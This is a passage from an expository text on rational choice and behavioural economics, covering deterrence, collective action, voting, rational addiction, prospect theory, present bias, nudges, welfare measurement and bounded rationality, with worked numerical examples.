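Prison had a much larger effect on financial crime in Finland, where Kristiina Huttunen and colleagues studied 44,611 defendants. Finnish courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges are harsher than others, so the researchers could compare similar defendants who did and did not go to prison. According to the American Economic Association's *The effect of prison sentences on financial crime* (2026), a prison sentence cut the probability of another charge within three years by 43 percentage points. In fraud cases, it also cut by 27 points the probability that a colleague would commit a financial crime. Finnish prisons emphasise rehabilitation, which may explain part of the effect on defendants but can hardly explain the effect on colleagues. However, the study compared prison with no prison rather than longer sentences with shorter ones, and the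 sentences averaged only 142 days. For violent crime, the Council on Criminal Justice's *Impact of Long Sentences on Public Safety* (2024) concludes that longer sentences deter at best modestly more than shorter ones.

If certainty of punishment deters offenders more than severity, the reason may be that they are impatient rather than that they like risk. Suppose a man counts each year in prison as 0.8 times as bad as the year before it. Five years are then as bad as 3.4 first years, and ten years are as bad as 4.5. Doubling his sentence makes it only a third worse, while doubling his chance of conviction makes the expected punishment twice as bad. Another possibility, described in Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence*, is that people overestimate the likelihood of rare events, so small changes in a low perceived chance of arrest may have large effects. Becker's prediction about certainty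 could come true because offenders like risk, discount the future heavily or misjudge the odds, and we cannot tell which from crime rates alone.

### Why large groups should fail to cooperate

In Becker's account, an offender keeps the gains from his crime. The economist Mancur Olson studied cases where the gains from people's efforts go to a whole group. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that self-interested people will not necessarily work towards a common goal just because they would all benefit from it. Many social scientists had assumed that they would.

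Suppose 10,000 farmers want a favourable law, and every $50 they spend on lobbying raises their combined income by $500, shared equally. If they all contribute, each pays $50 and gains $500. But a single farmer's $50 raises his own income by only five cents, whatever the others do, so he keeps his money. In a group of five, it would raise his income by $100, so he would pay. Olson accepted that members of small groups may contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for the group, and that the largest members tend to pay more than their share of the cost.

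Olson argued that a large group needs either coercion or a separate benefit that only contributors receive. In his view, unions in most circumstances cannot survive without compulsory membership, and large lobbies get their members and power from their other activities rather than from lobbying. He granted that altruistic or irrational people might cooperate anyway but thought this usually had no practical importance.

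The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that do cooperate. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, whose residents have shared their mountain pastures for centuries. Under a rule dating from 1517, no villager may send more cows to the pastures in summer than he can feed through the winter. Cheating is hard to hide, because the herdsmen's count of each family's cows also determines its share of the cheese. The official who fines people for exceeding the quota keeps half the money. For timber, the forester marks the trees, and teams of households cut them and stack the logs in roughly equal piles. A lottery then assigns the piles, so nobody gains by stacking unfairly.

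Much of this fits Olson's theory, since Törbel has only about 600 people and its official has a selfish reason to enforce the rules. The small fines in the villages and irrigation systems that Ostrom studied fit less well. They were rarely more than a small fraction of what a person could gain by breaking the rules. In the irrigated farmlands of Spain, a farmer who stole water in a dry season might save his entire crop, yet few farmers stole. Becker's formula can accommodate this if a thief also loses his neighbours' trust, or if most farmers think that stealing water is wrong. In *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, Ostrom (2000) later built models that include "rational egoists" along with people who cooperate if others do and people who are willing to punish those who don't. She chose her Swiss, Japanese, Spanish and Philippine cases partly because they had all lasted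 at least a century, so they show that users can police themselves but not how often they succeed.

### Why anyone votes

An election is a collective effort with millions of members, so Olson's argument implies that hardly anyone should vote. Anthony Downs had already raised the problem in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and in 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook put it into a formula. The return from voting is

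R = pB − C

where p is the probability that one vote decides the election, B is how much the voter gains if her side wins, and C is the cost of voting. If p is one in ten million and B is $10,000, then pB is a tenth of a cent. If voting takes half an hour and she values her time at $10 an hour, it costs her $5, or 5,000 times as much. She would need a stake of $50 million to break even.

Downs noticed that the argument against voting undermines itself if everyone accepts it, because a lone voter would then decide the election. That implies that some people will vote, but in a large electorate it does not take many voters to make the chance of deciding the election tiny again. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan suggested in 2007 that voters may care about other people's gains. If the better candidate would make 300 million people $100 better off, a vote with a one in ten million chance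 of deciding the election is worth $3,000 to the country on average. A voter who cares about a stranger 1% as much as about herself would value that at $30, easily enough to get her to the polls. This explanation works only if she is fairly confident that her candidate is better for everyone else.

Riker and Ordeshook's own solution was to add a term, D, for the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty and expressing support for a party or for democracy:

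R = pB − C + D

With the numbers above, she votes if D is worth more than about $5, so her decision depends almost entirely on D. If we infer D only from the fact that she voted, the formula reduces to the claim that people vote when they want to.

The term is more useful if researchers can use something other than turnout to change it. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer did this in an experiment with 180,000 households before a 2006 primary election in Michigan. They sent 80,000 of the households one of four letters and the rest nothing.

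| Letter | Turnout |
|---|---|
| None | 29.7% |
| Reminder of civic duty | 31.5% |
| Reminder, and notice that researchers were studying turnout | 32.2% |
| Reminder, and the household's own voting record | 34.5% |
| Reminder, and the household's and neighbours' voting records | 37.8% |

The last two letters also promised an updated record after the election. An appeal to duty alone raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, while the prospect of neighbours finding out raised it by 8.1. So at least part of D is concern about what other people will think. That concern can't be the whole explanation, since nearly 30% of the people who got no letter voted in a low-profile primary.

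### Addiction as a plan

Addiction looks like the hardest case for a theory of consistent choice. In their 1977 paper, Stigler and Becker treat a heroin user as someone who uses the drug to produce euphoria. Each dose makes later doses less effective, so he may take more heroin while getting less euphoria, without any change in his tastes. They concluded that if he foresaw all this and took heroin anyway, he is better off than he would be if someone had stopped him.

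Becker and Kevin Murphy developed this into a full theory of rational addiction in 1988. In their model, past use builds up a stock, S, that fades gradually. A larger stock makes the user worse off overall, but it also makes the next dose more valuable to him. He knows this, and he chooses today's dose as part of a plan for his whole life. One simplified version gives the equation

cₜ = θcₜ₋₁ + βθcₜ₊₁ − γpₜ

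where c is consumption in each year, p is the price, β is the discount factor, and θ and γ are positive. The term for next year's consumption is what sets the theory apart. If a smoker expects cigarettes to cost more next year, he should smoke less now, because smoking now would strengthen a habit that is about to become expensive. A smoker who never looked ahead would not respond until the price rose.

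Becker, Murphy and Michael Grossman tested this in 1994 with cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985, and found that higher future prices did go with lower current sales. But their estimates implied that smokers discount the future more heavily than seems plausible. In 2004, Christopher Auld and Paul Grootendorst applied the same kind of test to other goods and found that milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Sales tend to move smoothly from year to year for many reasons, so the test can indicate addiction where there is none.

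Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi found better evidence of foresight in 2001. When states announced cigarette tax rises in advance, smoking fell before the price went up. But Gruber and Kőszegi also showed that forward-looking smokers with self-control problems would respond in much the same way. Whether smokers have these problems matters for policy, because taxing cigarettes can benefit those who do, whereas in Becker and Murphy's model only the harm that smokers do to others can justify the tax.

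### As if, and after the fact

Few smokers would recognise their own reasoning in Becker and Murphy's equations. Milton Friedman gave the standard defence of such models in his 1953 essay on method, where he argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions. An expert billiards player doesn't calculate angles with formulas, but we can predict his shots well by assuming he plays as if he did. Similarly, firms that fall far short of maximum profits tend to go out of business, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised profits, however their managers make decisions.

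Daniel Hausman compares judging a model only by its predictions to buying a used car after a road test without looking under the hood. A road test can't cover every condition in which we will use the car, so we also want to know whether the engine is sound. Similarly, two models of smoking can predict the same response to an announced tax but differ on whether the tax is good for smokers. To choose between them, we need to know which model's assumptions are true.

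Donald Green, who later helped run the Michigan experiment, and Ian Shapiro argued in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) that political scientists often look for a model to fit facts they already know, and that when a prediction fails, they adjust the model until it fits. For example, theorists had predicted that almost nobody would vote, and when millions did, some of them added a sense of duty to the model.

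Bernard Grofman had defended the voting model in 1993, arguing that it explains changes in turnout better than the level of turnout. More people should vote when a race is close or when voting becomes easier, and in general they do. Green and Shapiro were suspicious of theorists who limit a theory to the questions it answers well. The evidence is also less clear than it looks, because parties campaign harder in close races and may bring out voters who have never thought about p. But adding a term to a model is a fault only if the term can take whatever value is needed, and the Michigan letters show that researchers can test D independently.

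Debra Satz and John Ferejohn offered a more radical defence in 1994, arguing that rational choice theory works best where circumstances leave people little choice about how to act, as competition does for firms, and that its explanations in those cases are not about psychology. If they are right, we can learn little about people's motives from the theory's best predictions.

Becker himself gave an example of this in 1962. Suppose a shopper spends $12 by picking a point on her budget line at random. If coffee costs $1, she buys six cups on average, and if it costs $2, she buys three. She buys less coffee when the price rises, as the theory predicts, although she is not pursuing any goal. A successful prediction is evidence about motives only if people with different motives would have behaved differently. The Michigan experiment provides such evidence because the letter listing the neighbours'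 voting records did not change the chance of deciding the election, what was at stake or the time it took to vote. A person who cared only about those things would have ignored it.

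## The view that people have real preferences but make systematic errors

Becker assumed that drivers, voters and smokers pursue their aims competently. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and later the economist Richard Thaler, doubted this. Their work led to the view that people have preferences that deserve respect, but make predictable errors that can lead them to choose something else. Ana may prefer curry to soup and still take the soup because the canteen puts it first in the line.

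The errors matter because they are predictable. Under the softmax rule, Ana's lapses are random, so she still takes the curry she prefers on most days, and an observer who counts her lunches will get her ranking right. But if putting the soup first makes her take it eight days in ten, counting more lunches makes the observer more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Allais's choices

Suppose Ana faces Maurice Allais's 1953 lotteries, in which somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets. She first chooses between A and B, and then between C and D.

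| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A and D. With u for utility and prizes in millions, choosing A over B means that

u(1) > 0.89·u(1) + 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

Subtracting 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves 0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0). Choosing D over C gives the opposite inequality, so no utility function fits both choices.

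These choices break the independence axiom. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Leonard Savage, whose own theory includes a version of this axiom, was at first drawn to A and D in a similar pair of choices. He then laid out the tickets as above, decided he had made a mistake and changed his mind. Allais thought there was nothing to correct, because a sensible person may value certainty for its own sake.

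Financial training doesn't prevent the pattern. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version of the problem in which the prizes depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In one choice, 68% took a sure $25,000 over a gamble that could pay $75,000. When the experimenters removed a $25,000 prize that both options shared, 77% took the gamble. Fifty-three percent of the managers made both choices.

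Allais also devised a simpler problem, which Kahneman and Tversky made famous in 1979. Most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four. In expected utility theory, this also divides the difference in expected utility between the options by four, so it cannot reverse anyone's preference. Economists call the reversal the common ratio effect.

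### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain such anomalies. It replaces utility with a value function, v, which applies to gains and losses from a reference point, usually what the person has now. It also replaces each probability, p, with a weight, w(p). In the 1992 version, the median estimates for 25 graduate students gave

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88 for a loss of x

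w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

For losses, 0.69 replaces 0.61 in the weighting function.

The exponent 0.88 means that each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to matter more than an equal gain. The weighting function exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. It is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising the chance of winning from 90% to 100% has more effect than raising it from 60% to 70%.

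Suppose someone offers Ana a coin toss in which she wins $150 or loses $100. On average she would gain $25. Under prospect theory, the gain has a value of 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, and the loss has a value of −129.5 and a weight of 0.454. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 34.6 − 58.8, or about −24, so she refuses. She would need a prize of about $275 to accept.

The same functions reproduce the common ratio effect. The value of $3,000 is 1,148, and the value of $4,000 is 1,478. An 80% chance has a weight of only 0.607, so the chance at $4,000 is worth about 900 and Ana takes the sure $3,000. But the weights of 25% and 20% are close together, at 0.291 and 0.261. A 25% chance of $3,000 is then worth 334 and a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 386, so she chooses the chance at $4,000.

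The 1992 version applies the weighting function to the chance of getting a given prize or better when a gamble has several prizes. A prize's weight is how much including it raises the result. The original version weighted each probability separately, so it could predict that someone would prefer a plainly worse gamble. With the 1992 weights, Ana chooses A and D in Allais's problem if $5 million is worth between 1.05 and 1.47 times as much to her as $1 million. Under the students' value function, it is worth 4.1 times as much, which implies B and D. The mismatch may arise because Tversky and Kahneman estimated that function from gambles over a few hundred dollars at most.

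*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. When the countries were pooled, 94% of the results on single questions replicated, as did 12 of the 13 contrasts between pairs of questions. Most of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose.

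Ruggeri and colleagues also calculated that prospect theory could fit 91% of the pairs of answers and expected utility about 44%. The 91% is less impressive than it looks, because random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. Two questions with two options each allow four patterns of answers, and three of them fit the theory. Random answers would fit expected utility 50% of the time, which is more often than people's actual answers did.

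### How much of the common ratio effect is noise

Careless choices could also produce the common ratio effect. Suppose Ana's preferences obey expected utility, the sure $3,000 is two units better for her than the gamble, and she chooses by the softmax rule with a scale of 1. She takes the sure money 88% of the time. Dividing the probabilities by four shrinks the gap to half a unit, so she takes the 25% chance of $3,000 only 62% of the time. If she makes each choice once, she shows the common ratio effect with probability 33% and the opposite pattern with probability 7%. An experimenter who tested a thousand people like her would find a strong common ratio effect even though all their preferences obey expected utility.

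McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking 900 people online to state the amounts of money that would make two options equally good. In our example, Ana would state the sure sum that is as good as an 80% chance of $4,000. She would also state the sum for which a 25% chance of winning it is as good as a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, the two sums are equal, and if her errors are too high as often as too low, the errors should not favour either sum. They found no systematic preference of the common ratio kind. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and used those choices to show how noise can produce the common ratio effect.

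Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that stated amounts have biases too. If a person errs in judging how good an option is, her errors will not generally average out when she converts her judgments into dollars. They recommend checking whether the majority choice changes, because noise of the kind described above can pull Ana's 88% down towards 50%, but not below it. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2023), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found the effect in 59% of 143 experimental designs and its reverse in 10.5%. On Echenique and Tserenjigmid's stricter test, the figures are 41% and 7%.

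This test can still mislead when people differ and each makes the choice only once. Suppose 58% of a group prefer the sure $3,000 by two units and 42% prefer the gamble by ten. With the same softmax noise, 51% of the group take the sure money but only 39% take the 25% chance of $3,000, so the majority flips even though everyone's preferences satisfy expected utility theory.

Testing people one at a time is therefore better. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times while a computer timed them. People tend to choose faster and more reliably when one option is much better than the other, so response times provide information about preferences that choices alone do not. The researchers counted a student as preferring one option only if, at every cut-off time, she had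 chosen it at least as often as the other. They could identify a preference in about 89% of cases, whatever the form of the utility function or the noise.

In the three common ratio problems, between 52% and 65% of students preferred the riskier option when neither option was certain, but only 9% to 14% did when the alternative was certain. Of the three problems modelled on Allais's original choices, two showed the expected shift, of 15 to 18 percentage points, and the third showed none.

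The size of the effects also depends heavily on the numbers in the problem. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, asked 2,102 people for valuations across 20 combinations of probabilities. They found both the common ratio effect and Allais's original effect when the probabilities were close to those in the classic examples. Over much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest and Allais's effect was reversed. No leading alternative to expected utility, including prospect theory, predicts that combination.

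These results suggest that many people give extra weight to certainty in problems like the classic ones, but that noise has inflated estimates of how many do. They are also evidence against treating prospect theory's weighting function as a general law. Even where the theory fits, it only describes what people do and doesn't show whether loss aversion is an error or a taste.

### Present bias

Errors can also involve time. Constant discounting rules out reversals of plans, but in 1997 the economist David Laibson used a simple model that allows them, because people give extra weight to the present. Suppose Ana counts everything later than today at 0.7 of its value. Over a month, ordinary discounting is small enough to ignore, so her total is

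(value today) + 0.7 × (value on all later days)

She can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. The $110 is worth 0.7 × 110 = 77 to her, so she takes the $100. If she chooses between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, both are in the future, so they are worth 70 and 77 to her, and she picks the $110. But if she can reconsider on day 30, the $100 will be available at once, and she will switch to it even though only the date has changed.

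If Ana foresees the switch, she may want to prevent it. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) offered customers of a bank in the Philippines an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or a savings goal they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28% of those offered it signed up. People who don't foresee the switch make poor plans. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier (2006) found that American gym members who paid a monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit.

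The evidence from choices between sums of money is weaker. Someone with savings or a credit card doesn't have to spend a payment on the day it arrives, so her choice of $100 today is little evidence of when she wants to spend it. Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger (2015) found little present bias when students allocated money over time, but more when they allocated tedious work.

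### Defaults and nudges

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed how employees joined its pension plan. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up. After that, the company enrolled them automatically at 3% of pay unless they opted out. Employees had the same options under both rules, but about 86% of those hired under the new rule participated, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the change. Many of the new participants also kept the default contribution and the default fund, a combination that few people had chosen for themselves.

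If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37% of employees would be in the plan under one rule and out of it under the other. An economist who inferred these employees' preferences from their enrolment would conclude that they wanted a pension or that they didn't, depending on the rule.

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein based a policy approach on such findings in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for example through the default or the order of options, without removing any option or changing its cost much. They argued that somebody has to choose a default anyway, so it should be one that makes people better off "as judged by themselves".

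Researchers disagree about how much nudges achieve. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found a substantial average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) replied that journals tend to publish studies in which nudges succeed. After correcting for this bias, they estimated the average effect at 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) avoided this bias by obtaining every trial run by two large American nudge units, 126 trials covering 23 million people. Nudges in these trials raised the targeted behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

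These averages cover reminder letters and cafeteria layouts as well as defaults, and the nudge units seldom changed defaults. Madrian and Shea's finding has held up much better than the average nudge. But James Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, after accounting for people who change jobs and cash out their pensions. That limits how much defaults can help people save for retirement, but it doesn't make enrolment a better guide to what employees want.

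### Judging welfare by the choices that remain

An economist who wants to design a default that employees would approve of must know what they want, but their choices conflict. Many behavioural economists respond by distinguishing the utility function that fits people's choices from a "true" one that measures their well-being. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, object that this lets the economist invent a measure that contradicts everything a person does. They propose to keep judging welfare by choices and to accept that choices sometimes don't settle which option is better.

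Bernheim and Rangel describe each choice by the options available and by an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect behaviour but that an evaluator should ignore. Examples are the default, the labels and the time of choosing. The economist then selects the choices that will count, called the welfare-relevant domain. Among those, x is better for a person than y if, roughly, she never chooses y when x is available.

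This rule ranks some of Ana's options despite her present bias. Suppose she can have $100 on day 30 or a different sum on day 31. Choosing a month ahead, she takes the later sum if it is more than $100. Choosing on day 30, she takes it only if it is more than about $143, since 0.7 × 143 is about 100. A later sum above $143 is therefore better for her than the $100, because she chooses it at both times. A later sum below $100 is worse, because she rejects it at both times. Between $100 and $143, her choices conflict and the rule does not rank the options.

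Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, their ranking has no cycles, so any finite list of options contains at least one to recommend. When a person's choices are fully consistent, the ranking matches ordinary revealed preference. The more her choices conflict, the fewer pairs of options it ranks. If an employee joins the pension plan under one default and stays out under the other, it ranks neither joining nor staying out above the other.

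The result also depends on what counts as an ancillary condition. An economist could avoid Ana's reversal by treating "$100, chosen on the day" and "$100, chosen a month ahead" as different goods. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else chose for her. A red car is still red when a planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But "chosen by Ana on the day" stops being true once the planner chooses, so if it were part of the option, her choices would give the planner no guidance. This test is a more practical limit on redescription than asking which differences a rational person may care about, although Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists may draw the line elsewhere.

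To reduce the gaps, an economist must exclude some choices from the domain, and the clearest reason to exclude a choice is that the chooser misunderstood her options. Bart Bronnenberg and colleagues (2015) studied purchases of headache remedies in the United States, where store brands contain the same active ingredients as national brands and cost less. The average shopper bought the national brand 26% of the time, and pharmacists only 9%. If a shopper pays more because she thinks the national brand contains a stronger drug, her purchase is a poor guide to what she wants. We can check her belief against the label without deciding which brand she ought to prefer.

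The programme needs tests like this one, which identify bad choices without assuming what the good ones would be. Calling Ana's choice of $100 today "impulsive" is not such a test. Bernheim and Rangel point out that one economist might discard her choice on the day as a lapse of self-control, while another might discard the choice she made a month earlier, because people can appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. We can't tell from her choices which economist is right, and even her use of a locked savings account would show only what she wants in advance.

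In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) argue that such a test should look for improvable choices, which someone with the same aims and information but perfect reasoning would have made differently. A choice may be improvable because the person misunderstood her options, or because she understood them but failed to find the best one. Some economists add that she may have the wrong aims, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that any evidence could prove this about someone who understood the choice and reasoned well. They also warn that discarding a sound choice is worse than missing a bad one, because economists can add more tests later, whereas discarding a sound choice may be used to justify overruling what the person wants.

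Checking for misunderstanding meets that standard better than the alternatives they tried, though it misses many errors of reasoning. But it does little to settle Ana's case. She can know both sums and both dates and still take the $100 on day 30, so both of her choices stay in the domain and the range from $100 to $143 stays unranked.

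## The view that people choose well given limited time and attention

Bernheim and colleagues compare people's choices with those of a perfect reasoner, who would work out the cost of every phone contract before picking one. Someone who picks a contract after ten minutes with the price lists will often fall short of that standard. But working out every cost would take her an evening, and the cheapest contract might save her only a few dollars. Many psychologists and economists argue that much apparent irrationality is a sensible use of limited time and attention rather than a mistake.

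### Satisficing

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing even slightly complex choices perform the calculations the standard theory requires. He suggested that they often just divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones and look for a satisfactory option. He later called this satisficing.

In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers often arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. It can therefore be reasonable to treat $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though this may seem irrational.

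Suppose, for example, that each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $12,000 and $16,000, and that waiting for another offer costs the seller $125. If she already has an offer of $15,000, the next one has a one in four chance of being higher, and if it is higher, the average difference is $500. Waiting would therefore gain her $125 on average, exactly what it costs, so $15,000 is the right price to wait for. She should accept any offer above it and refuse any below it.

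| Lowest offer she accepts | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after waiting costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any offer | 1 | $14,000 | $13,875 |
| $15,000 | 4 | $15,500 | $15,000 |
| $15,800 | 20 | $15,900 | $13,400 |

Holding out for nearly the top price is worse than taking the first offer. If a seller accepts $15,100 and a buyer with $15,900 turns up a month later, an observer would be wrong to conclude that she made a mistake or cared little about money.

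The seller needs to know the range of offers to work out this price. Simon suggested that people instead raise their standards when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when they are not. This takes little calculation but may not lead them to the best standard.

A chess player cannot calculate every possible line of play. Simon estimated that in the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player could go about 10²⁴ ways. When he looked only for moves that led to clearly won positions, he examined fewer than 100 lines in each of two test positions.

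### Simple rules and small samples

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer goes further and argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, even when thinking takes no time or effort. His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two German cities is larger, a person first checks the most reliable clue, such as whether one of them is the capital. If that doesn't distinguish them, she checks the next clue, perhaps whether either has a top football team. She bases her guess on the first clue that differs between the cities and ignores the rest.

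Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein (1999) compared take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. They used 20 prediction problems, including school dropout rates and house prices. On the cases used to fit both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best only to 71%, even though take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. Regression lost more accuracy because its weights, fitted to few cases, partly reflected chance patterns in those cases.

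But a complex method can also guard against such accidents. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018) found that giving the weaker clues less weight predicted better than ignoring them. Small samples are therefore a better reason to distrust complicated weights than to ignore information. The case for ignoring information is stronger once we count the time and attention it takes to use it.

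### Counting the cost of thinking

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a general principle. Among the ways of deciding that a person's brain can carry out, the best is the one with the highest value of

(expected utility of the result) − (expected cost of the thinking)

The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the time and attention. People who choose in this way are resource-rational.

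Suppose Ana's canteen offers two unfamiliar dishes. The main ingredient of each is worth 0 or 4 to her, and the sauce adds 0 or 1, with every combination equally likely. Learning both main ingredients takes time and effort worth 0.3 to her, and learning both sauces takes another 0.3.

| Way of deciding | Utility of lunch | Cost of thinking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
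| Check ingredients only | 3.5 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| Check ingredients, then sauces if tied | 3.625 | 0.45 | 3.175 |
| Check everything | 3.625 | 0.6 | 3.025 |

Ana does best by ignoring the sauces. At one lunch in eight, she will then take a dish that has the same main ingredient as the other but a worse sauce. Although she could choose better at each of those lunches, no other method would do better overall, given the penalty for checking. If that penalty were 0.2, the third method, take-the-best, would score highest.

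Working all this out would be far worse for Ana than ending up with a bad sauce. Lieder and Griffiths reply that people don't have to, because evolution and learning have already given them good rules for most decisions. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and offer the principle mainly as a way to build models of thinking.

### A reason for noisy choice

The softmax rule describes how often Ana makes errors but doesn't explain why she makes them. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay derive a version of the rule by assuming that gathering information takes effort. In their model, a person doesn't know how good each option is, but can investigate whatever she likes in as much detail as she likes. The effort required is proportional to how much her uncertainty falls. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is roughly the number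 of yes-or-no questions needed to resolve it. Identifying one of four equally likely possibilities takes two questions, so it requires twice as much effort as identifying one of two.

The best strategy then leads her to choose option x with probability

P(x) = P₀(x)·exp(v(x)/λ) / [sum of P₀(y)·exp(v(y)/λ) over all options y]

Here v(x) is the option's actual value, λ is the value Ana gives up for each unit of information she gathers, and P₀(x) is how often she chooses x on average over all the situations she thinks possible. If the options look alike before she investigates, every P₀ is the same and cancels out, leaving the softmax rule with β = 1/λ. On this account, Ana's errors are the ones that aren't worth the effort of avoiding. If the stakes triple, she gives the choice more attention, and at λ = 1 her chance of picking the better of two dishes that were one unit apart rises from 73%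 to 95%.

The model also handles duplicates better than the plain softmax rule. If Ana knows that the second pot of soup is identical to the first, she treats them as one option, and curry keeps its 73% share instead of falling to 58%.

When the options don't look alike in advance, an observer can mistake a person's expectations for her tastes. Suppose the better of curry and soup is worth 2 on any given day and the other is worth 1. Ana knows that curry is better on 68% of days, and λ is 1. She will choose curry on about 96% of the days when it is better and on 75% of the days when it is worse. To match her choices, an observer who knew each day's values and fitted an ordinary softmax rule would need to add about 2.1 units to the utility of curry. Ana doesn't have this extra liking for curry; she chooses it so often because she expects it to be good and doesn't always check.

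### Cognitive uncertainty

If people limit how much they think about a choice, they should often be unsure whether they have chosen well. In the main lottery experiment in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) asked 500 people online to state the sure sum they valued as much as a lottery, such as a 75% chance of $20. They then asked how certain participants were that the lottery was worth within 50 cents of that sum to them. Participants were less than fully certain about 83% of the valuations.

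Among people with no doubts about their answers, raising the chance of winning by 10 percentage points raised the stated value by about 7.3% of the prize. Among those who thought there was a 50% chance that their answer was off, it rose by only about 4%. Compared with confident people, unsure people valued long shots more and near-certainties less. Prospect theory explains this pattern with its weighting function, but the typical answer from people with no doubts showed almost no such weighting.

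One explanation is that people mix a rough estimate with a default answer. Suppose someone who is neutral about risk gives her estimate a weight of 0.6 and a default of half the prize a weight of 0.4. On average, she values a 90% chance at 74% of the prize and a 10% chance at 26%. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* describes why this may be sensible. If the brain represents information imprecisely, relying partly on prior expectations can be the best response. Enke and Graeber, in a column also titled *Cognitive uncertainty*, give the example of Barack Obama, who replied "This is 50:50" in 2011 after intelligence officers had put the probability that Osama bin Laden was in a certain compound at anywhere from 30% to 95%.

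Uncertainty might accompany the pattern without causing it, so Enke and Graeber made some lotteries harder to evaluate. For example, they replaced a 10% chance with a chance of (7×6/2 − 11)%. This raised average uncertainty by 45% and pulled the valuations further towards the middle. Two-stage lotteries had a similar effect in an earlier experiment, raising uncertainty by 23%. A fixed weighting function can't explain these changes, because the probabilities were the same. The experiments show that difficulty can produce the pattern, but not that difficulty explains the whole pattern when the probabilities are easy to read.

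In *Behavioral Attenuation*, Enke, Graeber and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern well beyond lotteries. They ran 31 experiments with 8,200 people, who decided how much to work at different wages, how much to save at different interest rates, and how much to give when giving did more or less good. In 93% of the experiments, less certain people responded less to whatever the researchers varied. On average, the response was a third weaker at 50% uncertainty than at zero. People were most certain, and responded most, near points where the answer was obvious, such as a wage of zero. Ryan Oprea has found the patterns of prospect theory even in tasks without risk.

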